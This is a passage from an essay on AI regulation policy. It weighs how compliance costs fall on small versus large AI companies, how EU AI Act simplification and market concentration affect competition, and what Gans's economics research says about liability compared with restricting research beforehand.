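Some compliance costs are about the same for companies of any size. If complying with a set of rules cost $10 million a year, OpenAI would spend 0.02% of its revenue on compliance, while Thinking Machines would spend almost 3%, even if its revenue reached the $360 million that FutureSearch forecasts for the end of 2027. California exempts companies of that size from its most demanding duties, and Europe has simplified its paperwork for small and medium-sized companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

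Losing some competitors isn't always bad for safety. The drillers that left the Texas market tended to be the dirtier ones, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a race between fewer AI companies can be less dangerous. But the remaining companies would find it easier to raise prices and influence politicians.

Rules can also delay useful products. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that this year's changes were mostly cosmetic and only provided more time. The EU admits that compliance has been more burdensome than it expected. Bengio and colleagues describe a wider dilemma in which acting too early can entrench ineffective rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm.

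Joshua Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, in the *Journal of Public Economics*, compares ways to regulate two competing lines of research when nobody yet knows how harmful either will be. Without regulation, the market puts too much research into whichever line is ahead. Gans finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards usually works better than restricting research beforehand, though the best policy depends on how large the harm could be relative to the benefits. Liability lets companies explore both lines until they learn more about the dangers. This advantage is much smaller for a disaster that would bankrupt the developer than for harm it can afford to repair.
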